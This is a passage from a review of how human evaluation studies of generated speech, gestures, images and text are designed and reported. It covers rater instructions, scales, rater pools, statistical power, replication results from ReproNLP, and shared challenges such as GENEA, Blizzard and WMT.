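The scores for FastSpeech2 and Tacotron 2 hardly change with what raters are asked to judge, but the score for VITS ranges from 2.95 to 3.98. VITS scores 0.78 points higher than Tacotron 2 when raters judge distortion, but 0.15 points lower when they are given a list that names fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise. That change is too large to be chance, even if the true confidence intervals are almost three times as wide as the published ones, as Camp and colleagues found for MOS tests at Google. One possible reason is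 that VITS produces the sound wave itself, whereas the other two relied on a separate vocoder that may have added distortion.

The smaller differences are less secure. VITS comes last in the bottom row by only 0.01 points.

Afterwards, Chiang and colleagues asked the raters with one-word labels what they had listened for. They named fluency, pronunciation, robotic sounds and noise, which is close to the list in the bottom row. Yet VITS came first in one group and last in the other. Raters with one-word labels took 32 minutes on average, and those with the list took 52, so the instructions may have changed how carefully people listened as well as what they listened for.

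In *Stuck in the MOS pit*, Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023) ran several listening tests on the same speech, varying the instructions about what to rate and the increment of the scale. Both changes affected the MOS of some systems but not others, which changed the gaps between them. In the conference papers they surveyed, recordings of real speech also scored higher on average when listeners rated quality than when they rated naturalness. Those papers differed in other ways too, so the survey is weaker evidence than the listening tests.

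Some studies combine naturalness and acoustic quality in a single score, as *SpeechSplice* (2026), a paper on controlling pronunciation, did. On its five-point scale, 4 means slightly unnatural but high-quality speech. A perfectly natural voice in a noisy recording fits none of the five descriptions, so each rater has to decide whether naturalness or acoustic quality matters more. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) calls even "naturalness" alone underspecified, because the impression depends on the context and the listener. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* warns that inexperienced listeners asked about quality may confuse the quality of the piece with that of the recording.

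Gesture researchers have motion rated on different qualities, and the choice of quality can change which system scores best. Of the 26 systems in the 2025 survey by Nagy and colleagues, 10 were rated for naturalness, 6 for realism, plausibility or believability, 5 for smoothness and 5 for human-likeness (some studies used more than one). A system that produces slow swaying could beat one that produces a lively speaker's abrupt movements on smoothness but lose to it on naturalness. Believability also depends on the character, since viewers may accept exaggerated movements from a cartoon that would look wrong on a realistic human. Ratings of how well gestures fit the speech partly reflect how good the motion looks.

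### Response format and scale steps

Some format changes are meant only to make differences easier to see. *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2019) let raters use half points because this gave slightly finer resolution at the top of the scale. Good systems now cluster there, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper on evaluating synthetic speech, that this hides differences between them. But the experiment by Kirkland and colleagues shows that step size can also change some systems' scores more than others'.

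Asking raters for more detailed judgments can also make them agree more. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared two ways of judging the writing inside generated pictures, such as the words on a sign. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.63 when they said only whether the whole text was correct and 0.89 when they marked each word.

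Rating whole pictures can also rank systems differently from rating each word. Suppose every picture should contain ten words. System A gets nine right every time, while system B gets all ten right in half its pictures and none in the rest. If raters mark a picture correct only when all ten words are right, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If they mark each word separately, A scores 90% and B scores 50%. Both rankings are right, but the first is based on how often a whole picture is correct and the second on the share of words that are correct.

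*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports such reversals in real ratings. The study compared four image generators on how well their pictures matched the prompts, using about 1,000 prompts from existing collections and another 1,000 written to test specific skills, such as counting or rendering text. Raters judged the pictures in several formats. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1 for three of them: marking each word of the prompt, giving one overall rating, and answering yes-or-no questions about details.

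| | Existing prompts: words | Overall | Yes/no | Skill prompts: words | Overall | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| SD1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

On the existing prompts, SD1.5 beats Imagen by 0.12 when raters mark words but loses by 0.08 when they answer questions. With this many prompts, the standard error of each difference is about 0.01, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The questions are one source of trouble. For a prompt that asked for a scene without cars, the yes-or-no question was whether there were cars, so pictures rated correct in the other two formats lost points.

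Wiles and colleagues then kept only the prompts on which raters agreed well. Conflicts between formats became rarer, and they disappeared on the skill prompts. But this filtering may remove prompts that matter to users, such as those that require specialist knowledge to judge.

The reference recording in a MUSHRA speech test can favor some systems over others. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Gulati, Sankar and colleagues, 2024) found that raters who have to match clips to a human recording give unduly low scores to systems that can sound better than the recording. A system that closely imitates the recording could therefore outscore one that listeners would otherwise prefer.

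There is less evidence about text. Khashabi and colleagues found that a five-step scale and a yes-or-no question gave similar results for generated answers, but they tested only one model, so they could not have found a change in ranking. Wiles and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues (2021) as showing that the design of the rating form and the raters' knowledge can significantly change results for text.

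### Why 4.1 out of 5 is not a 45% win rate

According to Nagy and colleagues, the gesture system DiffuseStyleGesture averaged about 4.1 out of 5 in its original study, while real motion averaged 4.2. In the original studies of ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture, two other systems, raters preferred the generated motion to real motion 43–47% of the time. All three systems look almost as good as real motion in these results, but an average rating of 4.1 is not necessarily equivalent to a preference rate of about 45%.

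A mean of 4.1 has no opponent, and a win rate needs one. Knowing the opponent's mean still isn't enough. Suppose one rater scores ten clips from a system and ten clips of real motion for the same speech, with averages of 4.1 and 4.2. In a forced choice, the rater would pick the clip with the higher score and choose at random when the scores are equal. Here are three ways the ten pairs could turn out:

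| System scores higher | Equal | System scores lower | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pairs | 9 pairs | 1 pair | 45% |
| 6 pairs | 0 pairs | 4 pairs | 60% |
| 3 pairs | 0 pairs | 7 pairs | 30% |

In the 60% case, the system is one point better in six pairs but usually two points worse in the other four. The size of these differences affects the average but not the win rate. Converting one into the other requires both systems' ratings for each clip, preferably from the same raters, and a rule for ties.

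People may score one image higher but prefer the other when they see the two side by side. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, ratings of single images predicted raters' side-by-side preferences only about 70% of the time, and these were the prompts that raters found easiest to agree on.

### Choice and length of stimuli

The rankings of image generators also changed with the prompts. SDXL has the highest average in all three formats on the existing prompts, and Muse has the highest in all three on the skill prompts. SD1.5 falls from second place to last in two of the formats. In significance tests, however, Wiles and colleagues found SDXL and Muse about equally good on the existing prompts. Still, a paper that used only the existing prompts would have given a different impression of which generator to choose than one that used only the skill prompts.

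Sample length can also favor some systems over others. A speech system that handles single sentences well may sound monotonous over a whole paragraph, and a gesture system may repeat itself in ways that raters miss in a short clip. In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed raters 20-second gesture clips instead of the 10-second clips common in earlier large studies. They wanted to reduce random choices, and they cite evidence that clip length affects how people perceive faults in motion.

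Studies that use longer stimuli often change other things too. In *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, raters judged how natural speech sounded when it was presented on its own, but how appropriate it was when it followed some context. They also heard full paragraphs in blocks of five and everything else in blocks of ten. A difference in scores between isolated sentences and sentences in context therefore can't be attributed to the context alone, because the question changed as well.

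### Display

Unlike speech, which can be played as a sound file, gestures have to be shown on a body. In their survey, Nagy and colleagues cite four papers that used stick figures and five that used untextured meshes (plain gray body shapes). Most studies used their own 3D character, and these characters differed in realism, artistic style and apparent personality.

Du and colleagues tested how the choice of character affects ratings by putting the same movements on seven characters, from a stick figure to a photorealistic reconstruction of a real person. They divided 180 people among the characters and asked them to rate real and generated motion. Real motion scored higher than generated motion for human-likeness by 2.65 standard deviations on the photorealistic figure and by 0.88 on the stick figure. The number of raters needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its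 size, so a study with the stick figure would need roughly nine times as many raters as one with the photorealistic figure.

The choice of character mainly changed the size of the gap between real and generated motion, since real motion rated higher on every character. Detail helped, but full photorealism may not be necessary. In a second test, raters saw real and generated motion side by side with the sound off. Their responses separated the two better with the photorealistic figure or a textured mesh than with the stick figure, and the results for the photorealistic figure and the mesh did not differ significantly.

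Du and colleagues pooled the output of three gesture systems, so their experiment cannot show whether the character changes the systems' ranking. It could well do so, because a stick figure with simplified hands would hide one system's poor finger movements but not another's poor posture.

*From Audio to Photoreal Embodiment* (2024) offers some evidence that the way motion is displayed affects ratings. About 70% of raters preferred the paper's new system to the strongest baseline on both plain meshes and photorealistic figures, but more of them preferred it strongly on the photorealistic figures. A study that recorded only the winner would have missed this difference. The new system rivaled real motion on meshes but fell behind it on photorealistic figures, where 43% of raters strongly preferred the real motion.

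In another experiment, Du and colleagues kept the body the same and changed only the face. Raters thought the gestures fit the speech better when the face had simple lip movements and blinks than when it was frozen. If one research group animates the face and another doesn't, part of the difference between their gesture scores may come from the face.

Virtual reality came much closer to shifting all scores by the same amount. In *Gesture Evaluation in Virtual Reality* (Werner, Beskow and Deichler, 2024), 30 people rated three gesture systems and real motion, once in a headset and once on a flat screen.

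| | Flat screen | Virtual reality | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real motion | 3.48 | 3.61 | +0.13 |
| System SG | 3.46 | 3.62 | +0.16 |
| System SF | 2.93 | 3.06 | +0.13 |
| System SJ | 2.58 | 2.69 | +0.11 |

The overall average rose from 3.11 to 3.24, and the order of the three systems did not change. Werner and colleagues suggest that virtual reality mainly benefited real motion, but these averages don't support that, since SG gained slightly more than real motion. The systems were at least 0.35 points apart, so a small effect on any one of them could not have changed their order. Systems with closer scores would be a harder test of whether the order holds.

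### Who the raters are

Chiang and colleagues also asked different groups of raters the same question. Most of these tests used Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. A "good record" means at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. The national groups on MTurk had to meet this standard too.

| Raters | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
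|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, anyone | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| MTurk, good record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| MTurk, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| MTurk, United States | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| MTurk, United Kingdom | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| MTurk, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| Prolific, United States | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| Students in Taiwan | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |

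Filtering workers by past record made almost no difference, but filtering them with a listening test made a large one. Chiang and colleagues gave 90 workers with good records ten pairs of clips, each with one human and one synthetic voice, and asked which sounded more natural. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human voice. Only the 29 who chose it more than 70% of the time could take the next test. The gap between the lowest and highest average scores in that test was 0.99 points, compared with 0.24 when anyone could take part.

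Careless raters explain much of this. Someone who clicks at random gives every system the same score on average, which pulls the systems' averages together. Removing these raters spreads the averages apart and should not reverse a true order. FastSpeech2 lost its lead over Tacotron 2 after the filter, but that lead was only 0.08 points and not statistically significant.

However, the filter selects raters who prefer human voices, which partly guarantees a larger gap between the systems and the human recordings. It also slightly favors raters who dislike FastSpeech2, because four of the ten test pairs used that system and three used each of the others.

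British raters gave all three systems lower scores than Indian raters did, but both groups ranked them in the same order. The gap between VITS and the human recordings was 0.54 points in Britain and 0.05 in India, so whether VITS is "on par with human speech" depends on where the raters live. Chiang and colleagues suggest differences in accent, tolerance and headphones as possible reasons, but did not test them.

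The tests on different platforms differed in more than the platform itself. Prolific checks people's identity more strictly, and its test had only 9 raters, few enough for individual taste to matter a lot, while the MTurk and student tests had 90 each. The wording experiment included a near-repeat of the Prolific test, with the same question and country but only native English speakers. Tacotron 2 scored higher than VITS in the near-repeat (3.23 against 3.14), but VITS had scored higher in the original test (3.12 against 3.02). Some of the rankings in these twelve tests may therefore differ only because different people took part.

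Pay is unlikely to explain the difference between platforms, because raters earned almost the same per clip on both, with $0.90 for 20 clips on MTurk and $10 for 200 clips on Prolific. Chiang and colleagues did not vary pay separately, so their results do not show how it affects ratings. But a flat fee rewards speed, since at $10 per session the group that finished in 32 minutes earned about $19 an hour and the groups that took 52 minutes earned about $12. Du and colleagues avoided this by paying £9.50 an hour.

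Video researchers also choose different kinds of raters. *TempoControl* (2025), a paper on controlling when objects appear, used graduate students in computer vision and related fields. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (2025) used three experienced raters, and *VGA-Bench* (2026) invited only non-experts. Expertise didn't make up for missing information in *TempoControl*, where several of the students said that timing was hard to judge when two clips differed by only a second or two, and that knowing when the object was supposed to appear would have helped.

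### When different goals call for different designs

Studies may differ in design because researchers want to know different things. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test for systems that generate video with sound, is a good example. Its raters compared speech side by side because it is easier to say which of two voices sounds more natural than to give each a score. They scored the on-screen text in each video separately because, if two systems both produce gibberish, a comparison ends in a tie and hides that both failed.

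A study should test a system under conditions that match its intended use. Raters should judge a virtual reality character in virtual reality, and they should hear more than isolated sentences from an audiobook voice. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* advises reviewers not to demand a basic naturalness test from every paper, especially where no comparable earlier system exists.

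But goals explain only part of the variety. Nagy and colleagues found that gesture researchers do not choose their words to suit the type of character, though it would make sense to ask about realism for photorealistic characters and about something else for cartoons. Several of the video studies above have raters judge much the same thing, how good a clip looks or how well it matches its prompt, but some use rankings, others five-point scores and others choices between two clips.

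When studies have different goals, their results may not be comparable even if each design suits its purpose. Suppose one group shows that its voice is pleasant over a chapter of a novel, and another shows that its voice is clear in a noisy car. A publisher choosing a narrator still has no evidence of how pleasant the second voice would be over a chapter. To compare them, someone would have to play the same listeners the same chapter in both voices. Yang and colleagues conclude that any new comparison based on mean opinion scores requires raters to judge the old and new speech together in one test.

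## Unreported details, small samples and repeat studies

Readers can correct for some differences between two studies, but only if they know how each was run. Suppose again that system A beat a shared baseline in 70% of its votes and system B beat it in 80%. A's raters had to pick a winner, but B's paper does not state whether its raters could call a tie. If they could not, B should beat A in 63% of votes. But perhaps half of B's 100 comparisons ended in ties, and the researchers dropped these and calculated 80% from the remaining 40 wins and 10 losses. If the raters who called ties had been made to guess, B would have won only about 65% of its votes. B would then be expected to beat A in only 44% of votes, which would make A the better system. Unless B's paper reports how ties were handled, readers cannot tell whether the studies differed in this way, so they cannot correct for it.

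Unreported instructions cause the same problem. VITS ranked first or last among three well-known speech systems depending on what the researchers told raters to consider. If a paper reports a naturalness score without the instructions, readers can't tell which kind of test produced it.

### What papers leave out

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, measured how often such details are missing. They read 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which had people judge long, free-form text such as summaries, stories or dialogue. For the first human evaluation in each paper, they checked 20 details that matter for understanding or repeating it. Here are some of them:

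| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities judged | 98% |
| Number of samples judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Method for resolving disagreements | 30% |
| Rating interface | 28% |
| Steps to ensure careful rating | 22% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | just under 10% |
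| Filtering of unreliable ratings | 6% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Not every detail applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to report 15 or 16. Only five reported more than 13.

These figures are generous because the team gave credit for any mention. A phrase like "three graduate students" would probably count as reporting both the number of raters and their background, but a reader would still not know whether the students were native speakers or knew which system was new. Of the papers that described their raters, 13% included their own authors among them, who may recognize their system's output.

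The percentages are approximate. In a trial on five papers, three of the team's readers gave the same answers as the two lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions. A difference of a few points between two rows of the table therefore means little, but errors of that size cannot explain why nearly all papers name the qualities judged while so few report a measure of uncertainty.

Reporting does not seem to be improving either. When the team had an AI model label 1,891 papers from 2023 to 2025, reporting rates stayed much the same. Human evaluation itself became less common in this kind of research. At the ACL conference, the share of papers on long-form text that included it fell from about 66% in 2023 to about 44% in 2025. Researchers also increasingly check AI judges against human ratings, and poorly described studies are a poor standard for this.

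Lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving out details of how a study was run. Mei and colleagues fit the essentials of their study into one paragraph, and a conference paper can put the full instructions in an appendix.

Older surveys had found similar problems. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers published at two text-generation conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers used 204 names for the qualities that people rated, which the team reduced to 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, including grammaticality, readability, human-likeness and various mixtures, so two papers that each report a more fluent system may have measured different things. More than half of the papers defined none of their qualities.

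The numbers 71 and 15 are rough, because in tests on other papers the team's members agreed only a little better than chance about which quality a study had measured. That low agreement also supports their complaint, since they were specialists with the papers open. In 2023, Otani and colleagues found similarly poor descriptions in image-generation papers and proposed a common protocol in response.

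### How many votes are enough

None of the 284 papers used a power analysis. A study's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which means missing a difference of that size in one study out of five.

Suppose raters in general prefer system A to system B 55% of the time, and a study collects n independent votes. If the systems were equally good, A's share of the votes would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed share must therefore be at least 1.96 × 0.5/√n above 50%. To have an 80% chance of clearing that line, the true win rate must lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it. The standard deviation is now √(0.55 × 0.45)/√n, so the study needs

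0.05 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / √n

which gives n ≈ 780.

That is about twice the 386 votes needed for an observed share of 55% to be significant. A system with a true win rate of 55% will score below 55% in about half of studies, so a study with 386 votes has only about 50% power.

The number of votes needed falls quickly as the lead grows. The last column shows the power of a study with 170 independent votes, because people judged 170 samples in the median study surveyed by Mei and colleagues.

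| True win rate | Votes needed for 80% power | Chance of detecting the lead with 170 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 25% |
| 60% | 190 | 75% |
| 65% | 85 | 98% |
| 70% | 47 | over 99% |

A study with 170 votes is large enough to show that a new system beats a weak baseline, but it will usually miss a small lead over a strong rival. It also exaggerates any small lead it does detect, because system A needs at least 98 of the 170 votes (57.6%) for a significant win, even if its true win rate is 55%. A reader who uses that published win rate in an indirect comparison starts with a number that is too high.

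The number of votes in a study depends on how many raters judge each sample. Among the surveyed papers that reported these figures, the median number of raters was three and the median number of judged samples was 170. Three raters would produce 510 votes if each judged all 170 samples, but only 170 if they divided the samples among themselves.

Even 510 votes from three people provide much less information than 510 votes from 510 people. As with repeated ratings in listening tests, votes by the same rater partly reflect that rater's taste, such as a preference for longer answers. With 170 votes per rater and a correlation of only 0.05 between two votes by the same rater, the variance of the estimated win rate is 1 + 169 × 0.05 = 9.45 times as large as with independent votes. The 510 votes therefore provide as much information as about 54 independent ones, which gives 80% power only if the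 true win rate is about 69% or higher.

Having the same three people judge more samples would hardly help. With this correlation, three raters can never provide more information than 3/0.05 = 60 independent votes, however many votes they cast. If each rater casts 25 votes, it takes 69 raters and about 1,720 votes to match 780 independent votes. The 0.05 is only an assumption, and real correlations will differ from task to task. The penalty disappears if the question is only what these three people prefer, but researchers almost always want to draw conclusions about people in general.

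A reader needs the number of raters and the number of votes each rater cast to make this correction. Almost a quarter of the papers in the survey do not even report how many raters they used.

### Trying to repeat published studies

Running a study again is a more direct way to find out whether its result is reliable. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it was even to begin this work for ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language systems to learn what makes results repeatable. The team searched papers published between 2018 and 2022 at the ACL conference or in a related journal. They had 116 papers left after excluding, among others, studies that would have cost more than $2,000 in raters' pay or needed specialists such as doctors.

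Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information to repeat the study. The team wrote to every paper's authors, and 39% replied. Many who replied could not help, most often because they had left a post, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. After several rounds of questions, the team had all the details it wanted for only 15 papers, or 13%. It chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five, some serious enough to make the conclusions unreliable.

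The team gave up its plan to repeat the studies exactly as published and decided instead to standardize each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two laboratories run it. Many of the results appeared through ReproNLP, an annual event for repeating evaluations of language systems.

### Which results held

The table shows 14 experiments from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of ReproNLP, counting each quality judged on one set of outputs as one experiment. Most of the figures come from *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) defines the two measures and provides the rankings for the reactions to headlines.

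For scores, the measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average, corrected for small samples. With two studies and a scale shifted to start at zero, this is almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average. For rankings, the measure is the share of system pairs that come out in the same order.

| What raters judged | Score difference, first repeat | Pairs in the same order, first repeat | Second repeat |
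|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of cross-language summaries | 1% | 6 of 6 | – |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases (2022 study) | 3% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Clarity of generated descriptions | 3% | 12 of 15 | – |
| Meaning kept in paraphrases (2021 study) | 5% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Acceptability of reactions to headlines | 10% | 2 of 3 | – |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 18% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
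| Fluency of scientific definitions | 21% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Readability of questions about stories | 26% | 3 of 3 | – |
| Meaning kept after a change of style | 30% | 6 of 15 | – |
| Fluency of text with controlled content | 35% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall quality of document summaries | 43% | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overall quality of reactions to headlines | 45% | 0 of 3 | – |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 52% | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
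| Errors in scientific definitions | 59% | 1 of 3 | – |

Rankings changed less than scores in several of these experiments. In the original study of questions about children's stories, the average readability scores were 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 out of 5. In the repeat they were 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14, so each fell by more than half a point but the order stayed the same. The fluency scores for scientific definitions also fell in both repeats without changing the order. In the 2025 overview, Belz and colleagues write that they have never seen scores match closely while the ranking changed substantially. This is partly because small changes in scores can only reverse the order of systems that scored nearly the same.

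But across all 21 repeats in the table, only 99 of 136 pairs of systems kept their order. That is 73%, when chance would give about 50%. The perfect results for three systems are weaker evidence than they look, because three systems have only six possible orders and a random ranking would match one time in six. Four paraphrase systems keeping their order twice, as in the 2021 and 2022 studies, is much less likely to happen by chance.

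Some of the reversals are harmless, but others are not. In the study of clarity, the three pairs that changed order had been at most 0.29 points apart on a seven-point scale. But in the study on changing the style of a sentence, one system had the highest score for keeping the meaning, 90 out of 100, about 21 points ahead of the weakest. In the repeat, with the same number of raters, it scored 46 and came last.

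Two repeats of the same experiment can also disagree. One laboratory's scores for the meeting summaries had a correlation of 0.99 with the original scores, while the other's had a correlation of 0.01. A single repeat therefore cannot settle whether the original result was right. For three experiments with conflicting results, Belz and colleagues had AI models do the raters' task. The models' ratings agreed with the original study in two of them, and the third was unclear. This agreement is only weak evidence that the original raters were right, because AI models can share a bias.

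### Why some studies repeat better

Belz and colleagues compared 26 experiments from the 2023 to 2025 rounds to see which designs were associated with stable scores. Of the 14 with at least seven raters, 13 had a coefficient of variation below 23%. The coefficient averaged 16% when raters compared outputs and 23% when they rated each output directly. Scores were least stable when raters had to count things. When two people counted redundancies in generated text, the repeat differed from the original by 150%.

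These patterns come from comparing different studies, whose designs differed in more than one way. The measure also depends on the scale. It divides by the distance from the bottom of the scale, so changes look small on a scale from −100 to 100, where most systems score near the middle, and large for average ranks between 1 and 2. For example, one summarizer's average rank moved from 1.38 to 1.27, which counts as a difference of about a third. In the paraphrase studies, however, both the rankings and the scores held up, so their good results are not just a product of the scale.

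Sample size probably matters most to whether a repeat study gets similar results. When Google repeated its listening tests with about 1,000 clips each, average scores moved by only 0.07 points. The original study of meeting summaries was much smaller, with four raters and ten items per system.

Better reporting and larger samples may not solve the whole problem. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, suggests that results may also be hard to repeat because it is difficult to put a number on a text's quality, if objective quality exists at all. The headline experiment fits this view. Its repeat reversed the order of all three systems on overall quality but kept the order of two of the three pairs on acceptability, a narrower yes-or-no question. But one experiment cannot show that vague questions are to blame, and the readability results repeated well even though readability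 is also fairly vague.

In all of these repeats, the laboratories used the original outputs and followed the original procedure as closely as they could, and the original authors had agreed to help. Studies whose authors never replied are not included, and they may well be worse. If about a quarter of pairs fail to keep their order under these favorable conditions, a comparison across papers with different prompts, raters and questions deserves even less trust. Belz and colleagues expected the 2025 round to be the last.

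### A datasheet for human evaluations

The Human Evaluation Datasheet is an attempt to make missing details less common. It is a standard form that researchers fill in for each experiment. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, present the third version of a form that first appeared in 2021. It has five sections:

- the paper and where to find its materials;
- the systems, with their task, inputs, outputs and languages;
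- the sample of outputs, the raters and the design of the experiment;
- the qualities judged;
- ethics.

The form asks for more detail than a typical paper reports. It asks how many outputs people judged and whether the researchers calculated the study's statistical power, and if so, for the method, the result and a link to the code. It asks separately whether the raters were experts, were paid, knew the authors or were authors themselves. For each quality rated, researchers give the name they used and match it to a standard list, which addresses the confusion over words like "fluency". They also enter the exact question raters were asked, the possible answers and the agreement between raters.

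Ideally, researchers complete the form before the study and publish it as a record of their plan. Afterwards they can add it to the paper as an appendix, or export it in a format that lets a program compare it with other datasheets. Two groups could then find out within minutes that only one of them allowed ties.

So far, the datasheet has been used mainly in ReproNLP, where organizers and participants fill it in for both the original and repeat studies. It has not changed ordinary practice much. Belz and Thomson write that complete sharing of details is still practically unheard of, and the survey by Mei and colleagues suggests the same. One reason is the effort required, which Shimorina and Belz (2022), who presented the second version, called "substantial". Belz and Thomson accept this but report that the form takes much less time after the first use.

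A more serious objection is that authors complete reporting checklists themselves and reviewers rarely audit them, as Mei and colleagues point out. The datasheet's web tool flags empty fields and impossible combinations of answers, but it cannot detect a wrong answer, verify that raters saw the systems in random order, or detect a bug that showed them the wrong outputs. Reviewers could check much of this if researchers published the stimuli and every rater's votes along with the form. Readers could then count ties in their own way and calculate the uncertainty from the actual raters' votes.

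## Shared challenges and common protocols

A complete datasheet would show how two studies differ but would not remove the differences. The oldest remedy is to rate all the systems in one study. In a shared challenge, an organizer sets many teams the same task, collects their outputs and has the same raters judge them all. Speech researchers have run the Blizzard Challenge since 2005, and translation researchers compare systems every year at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Gesture researchers held the GENEA (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) Challenge in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

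### What each step removes

*A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) describes the first GENEA Challenge. Each step of the challenge removes a reason why results from separate papers are not comparable.

| Step | GENEA 2020 | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Common data | 3 hours 40 minutes of one actor's speech and motion | training data, skeleton, file format |
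| Deadline | about six weeks, one entry per team | time available, several versions under one name |
| Hidden test set | 20 minutes of new speech, released eight days before the deadline | inputs, and tuning to them |
| Organizers choose the clips | 40 segments of about 10 seconds, picked before the entries arrived and kept secret | selection of flattering clips |
| Uniform rendering | one virtual figure and one rendering program | figure, camera, video quality |
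| One pool of raters | every rater judged all the systems | raters, question, scale, rival systems |

The challenge included seven systems, five from teams and two older ones as baselines. It compared all 21 pairs directly, more than the 19 direct comparisons Nagy and colleagues later found among 26 published gesture systems.

The original developers of the two baselines adapted them to the new data, a safeguard that most papers lack. The organizers also re-implemented a published system as a third baseline, but dropped it because the results were unsatisfactory. They suspected that it needed more training data or that they had tuned it badly.

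Kucherenko and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they attribute differences in the ratings solely to the methods that generated the motion. Three of the five teams used word representations trained on outside text, and some teams may have put far more work into the same six weeks than others. The ranking also applies only to the conditions that everyone shared. The figure's upper body moved but its hands stayed in a fixed pose, so the ratings could not reflect how well a system generated finger movements.

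Readers may not learn which method won. The organizers followed Blizzard's practice of publishing results under code letters and let each team decide whether to identify itself. Anonymity makes losing less embarrassing, which probably attracts more entries, but it also makes the ranking of little help to someone choosing a system.

Later GENEA Challenges were larger and harder. The 2022 edition replaced the single actor with 18 hours of conversations between different people, recorded with full-body and finger movements. The 2023 edition tested 12 entries and used 1,223 raters, up from 250 in 2020. To measure whether gestures fit the speech, the organizers began having raters compare matched motion with mismatched motion. Scoring this separately from human-likeness revealed a difference that a single overall score would have hidden: in 2022, some generated motion was rated more human-like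 than recordings of real people, but all of it fit the speech far less well than the recordings did.

### Nineteen voices in one listening test

Blizzard grew from 6 participants in 2005 to 19 in 2008, and had 19 again in 2009. *The Blizzard Challenge 2009* (King and Karaiskos, 2009) describes the fifth round. Teams could build an English voice from about 15 hours of recordings of one British man, a Mandarin voice from 10 hours of a radio presenter, or both. They then synthesized several hundred test sentences, some of which the organizers used in the listening tests.

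For the English tests, 482 people registered and 365 finished. Some were paid students in soundproof booths, some were speech experts, and others were volunteers recruited through a blog or mailing list. If one paper had used the students and another the volunteers, readers could not have compared the results. The mixture does less harm in Blizzard because each listener generally heard one clip from every system in each part of a test, so a strict listener was strict with every system.

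One team asked to withdraw after the listening test. King and Karaiskos removed its name but kept its scores in the tables. Its voice had influenced how listeners scored the others, so those results would have been harder to interpret without its scores. The organizers considered banning late withdrawals in future. In an ordinary paper, researchers can drop a system from the study without anyone noticing.

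A central test also has risks. In 2009, a small error in the scripts meant that fewer listeners than planned heard two teams' main English voices in one part of the test. The organizers found and reported the error, but if they had missed it, there would have been no second study to contradict the result.

### The many rating methods of WMT

WMT works on a larger scale. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers the evaluation of 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organizers collected translations from another 24 language models and online services. Teams could enter any of 30 language pairs, but people rated translations for only half of them.

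WMT has changed its rating method several times. WMT (2025) lists the years in which it collected the three older kinds of ratings. The 2024 round used error span annotation (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*), and the 2026 round used a side-by-side version of it.

| Method | Years | What raters do |
|---|---|---|
| Relative ranking | 2008–2015 | put translations of the same text in order |
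| Direct assessment | 2016–2022 | give each translation a score |
| Multidimensional quality metrics (MQM) | from 2020 | mark each error with its type and severity |
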